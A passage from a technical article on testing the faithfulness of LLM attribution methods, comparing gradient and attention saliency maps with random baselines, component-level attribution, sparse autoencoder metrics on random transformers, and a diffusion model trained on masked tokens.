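Half of the 28 gradient results are below 50%, compared with 4 of the 28 for maps of attention weights. Six of those 14 gradient results are within five points of 50%. The confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other low win rates extend about five points either way, so these six may be no worse than chance. The other eight are harder to attribute to chance. In one short review given to Llama 3.1, the gradient map highlighted "a" but not "gorgeous", "witty" or "seductive", and it lost to every random set. On the sentence pairs, however, the same model's gradient maps won 97% of the time.

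Some of the low figures may be due to the model more than the map. With the standard instruction, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of the sentence pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing among three labels. A model that cannot do the task may not rely on any particular words, in which case a map would have little to show. The wording of the instruction also had a large effect. In a separate check on GPT-2, the gradient's win rate was 15% with the standard instruction and 69% with one that asked for "true", "false" or "unknown".

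The results also depended on how words were removed. Basu and Chakraborty repeated the test, replacing the unwanted tokens with tokens from other texts, which keeps the length the same. On the sentence pairs with Llama 3.2, the win rate of attention maps fell from 86% to 43%, while that of gradient maps stayed at about 84%. In 5 of the 28 attention results, changing the method moved the win rate across 55%, the level they count as positive evidence. They recommend reporting both versions and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the map.

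The tests also covered French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic, and no method was best throughout. For Mistral, attention maps won 73% of the time in Arabic and gradient maps 40%, but in Turkish gradient maps won 72% of the time and attention maps 57%. The low score for GPT-2's gradient maps on French reviews needs caution, because they won only 15% of the time in the main comparison but 50% in another part of the paper with the same model, language and share of tokens.

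For three of the models on the sentence pairs, Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with the words that people had marked. The correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04.

### Scores that rise when more text is kept

A comparison with random scores can itself be unfair. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* examines a test that avoids a fixed cut-off such as 20%. The test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its saliency score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. It then compares the model's new prediction with the original one:

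sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

D is the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities, and D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. The problem is that the number of tokens kept depends on how high the scores are overall, so a map that gives every token 0.9 keeps nearly the whole text and does well without distinguishing between tokens.

The table shows how much this matters for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM, which the same study introduces, multiplies gradients by the attention layers' values and a softened version of their weights.

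| Map | Sufficiency | Average number of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Plain gradient | 0.087 | 21 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |

By this measure, random scores beat all three standard gradient methods, but they also kept about four times as many words.

To correct for this, the researchers raised each score in a map to a power α, chosen so that every method kept the same share of the text on average. For example, squaring the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives (0.81, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which lowers the average share kept from 60% to 39% without changing the ranking. They tested shares from 5% to 95% and took the area under the resulting curve.

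The correction reversed the order. Averaged over five datasets, the plain gradient now scored 0.50 on one model and 0.47 on the other, a version of Mistral, compared with 0.43 and 0.37 for random scores. The matching test of comprehensiveness, which removes the high-scoring tokens, was less favourable. The plain gradient beat random scores on one model, 0.88 to 0.78, but not on the other, 0.49 to 0.50. On short film reviews, it did worse than random scores on both models. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both, but only by a small margin on the second.

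Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text was kept. This may explain why Basu and Chakraborty, who kept a fifth, found that the gradient did worse than random tokens on short reviews with five of their seven models. The study doesn't establish whether the model needs many surrounding words to do the task at all or the maps rank the wrong words highest. The answer matters to readers because most people look at only the few darkest words.

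### Scoring parts of the model instead of words

Researchers also use gradients to find which parts of an LLM produce an answer. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, compared several methods for doing this. The parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each test used a pair of prompts with different answers, such as two addition problems. The gradient-times-input score of a part h was

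(h on the first prompt − h on the second) · gradient at h

The gradient was that of a contrastive target, the logit of the first answer minus the logit of the second.

To test a ranking, Arora and colleagues kept the top-ranked parts as they were and gave the others their values from the second prompt. They measured what fraction of the original logit difference remained as they kept more parts, and took the area under the curve. If the fraction stays at 0 until half the parts are kept and then rises steadily to 1, the area is 0.25. The area can exceed 1 because removing parts that oppose the answer can make the logit difference larger than the original.

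The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on four arithmetic tasks. The last column shows the results for ranking single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, where a random order scored 0.24 to 0.26.

| Task | Random order, whole parts | Gradient times input, whole parts | Integrated gradients, whole parts | Gradient times input, single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
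| Months | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.13 |
| Weekdays | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| Hours | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.11 |

Gradient times input did slightly worse than a random order on all four tasks when it ranked whole parts, while integrated gradients did well. But on four other tasks, which involved matching verbs to their subjects, gradient times input scored 1.10 to 1.26 with whole parts, almost the same as integrated gradients. When it ranked single neurons, it also did about as well as integrated gradients on arithmetic.

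A likely reason is that replacing a whole block alters the computation far more than replacing one neuron, and a gradient is a poor guide to the effect of a large change. On a benchmark of 12 combinations of task and model, Arora and colleagues found that the poorly performing gradient methods disagreed with their own method mainly about feed-forward blocks, not attention heads. However, the neuron scores were also separate for each token, so the size of the parts was not the only difference.

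The same benchmark shows how much the number of steps in integrated gradients can matter. On its validation set, gradient times input averaged 0.46, while integrated gradients averaged 0.82 with 5 steps, 1.30 with 10 and 1.29 with 30. The method introduced with the benchmark, which learns a ranking by training it to preserve the answer at many different cut-offs, averaged 2.06. It needs a set of example prompts and gives one ranking for the whole set, so it could not directly replace a map of a single text.

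These results show that gradient times input can be worse than chance on a modern LLM even when the same estimate, averaged over a path, is good. They concern parts of a model, so they do not show that gradient times input gives bad word maps on arithmetic prompts.

### Random transformers as a control for newer tools

Researchers now also compare trained and random models to test tools that do not make saliency maps, such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an LLM's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Researchers often use another language model to evaluate each feature. They have it describe the feature from texts in which the feature is active, then judge whether the marked tokens in a text fit that description. If its answers are accurate, the feature counts as interpretable.

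*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, although the random versions had learned nothing about language. The scores differed more for small models. As a control, the paper also tested the trained model with a new random embedding every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent vector. The scores then fell close to chance.

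A random network can score well because it still receives the same vector each time the same word appears. An autoencoder can easily find a feature that is active only for "tedious", and the judging model can easily describe that feature. The description may be accurate without showing anything about what the network learned.

The models did differ in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread grew in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The trained model's features therefore aren't necessarily worthless, but a high average score cannot show that they were learned. The autoencoders themselves may need a similar control. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders matched trained ones on several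 common tests.

### Training a model to cope with missing words

Basu and Chakraborty's results depended on how they removed words because ordinary language models never learn what a missing word means. Guide Labs, whose team includes Julius Adebayo, lead author of the 2018 randomisation tests, argues that developers should solve this problem during training. Its main example is its own product, the model Steerling-8B.

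Madsen and colleagues call a set of scores faithful to a model, for a given kind of change and a given tolerance, if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement.** The scores predict the observed effects of the changes to within the tolerance.
- **Validity.** The model was trained on inputs changed in this way, or its training explicitly prepared it for them.

For example, suppose a map predicts that masking "tedious" will lower a logit by 1.2, and the logit actually falls by 1.5. The error is 0.3, so the map passes on agreement if the tolerance is 0.5. But if the model never saw masked words in training, the unfamiliar input may have caused part of the fall, and the comparison then proves little.

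Steerling-8B meets the second condition for masked tokens because it is a diffusion language model, trained to restore masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. During training, the share of masked tokens varied at random between none and all of them. The mask token therefore came to mean "no information at this position", as it did in the smaller classifiers that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had trained on masked text.

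Guide Labs reports a moderate loss of ability, with Steerling-8B's average benchmark score within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison covers the whole design, which also forces each prediction through a layer of labelled concepts.

Steerling-8B scores the words of a prompt using integrated gradients, with the mask token's embedding as the baseline. The company illustrates this with a prompt in which darker shading marks the tokens that contributed most to a piece of the output. One example cannot establish that the predicted effects of masking each token match the actual effects, which would have to be compared over many prompts.

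One reason to want that comparison is that the model seems to have been trained only on the two ends of the path from the mask token to the real word. Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as made up of states the model was trained on, but in training each position held either a word or a mask, never a blend of the two. Sanyal and Ren's doubts about gradients at in-between points therefore still apply.

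The other reason is that integrated gradients changes all the words together, whereas the company defines a word's importance as the effect of masking that word alone. In the earlier example of f = x₁x₂, integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0.5, but setting either one to 0 lowers the output by 1. The scores would be half the correct size even if every masked input resembled the model's training data.

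A user of such a model can avoid both problems by masking each token in turn and recording the change. The training makes these measurements easier to interpret than they would be for an ordinary LLM, and the user could also check the gradient map against them.
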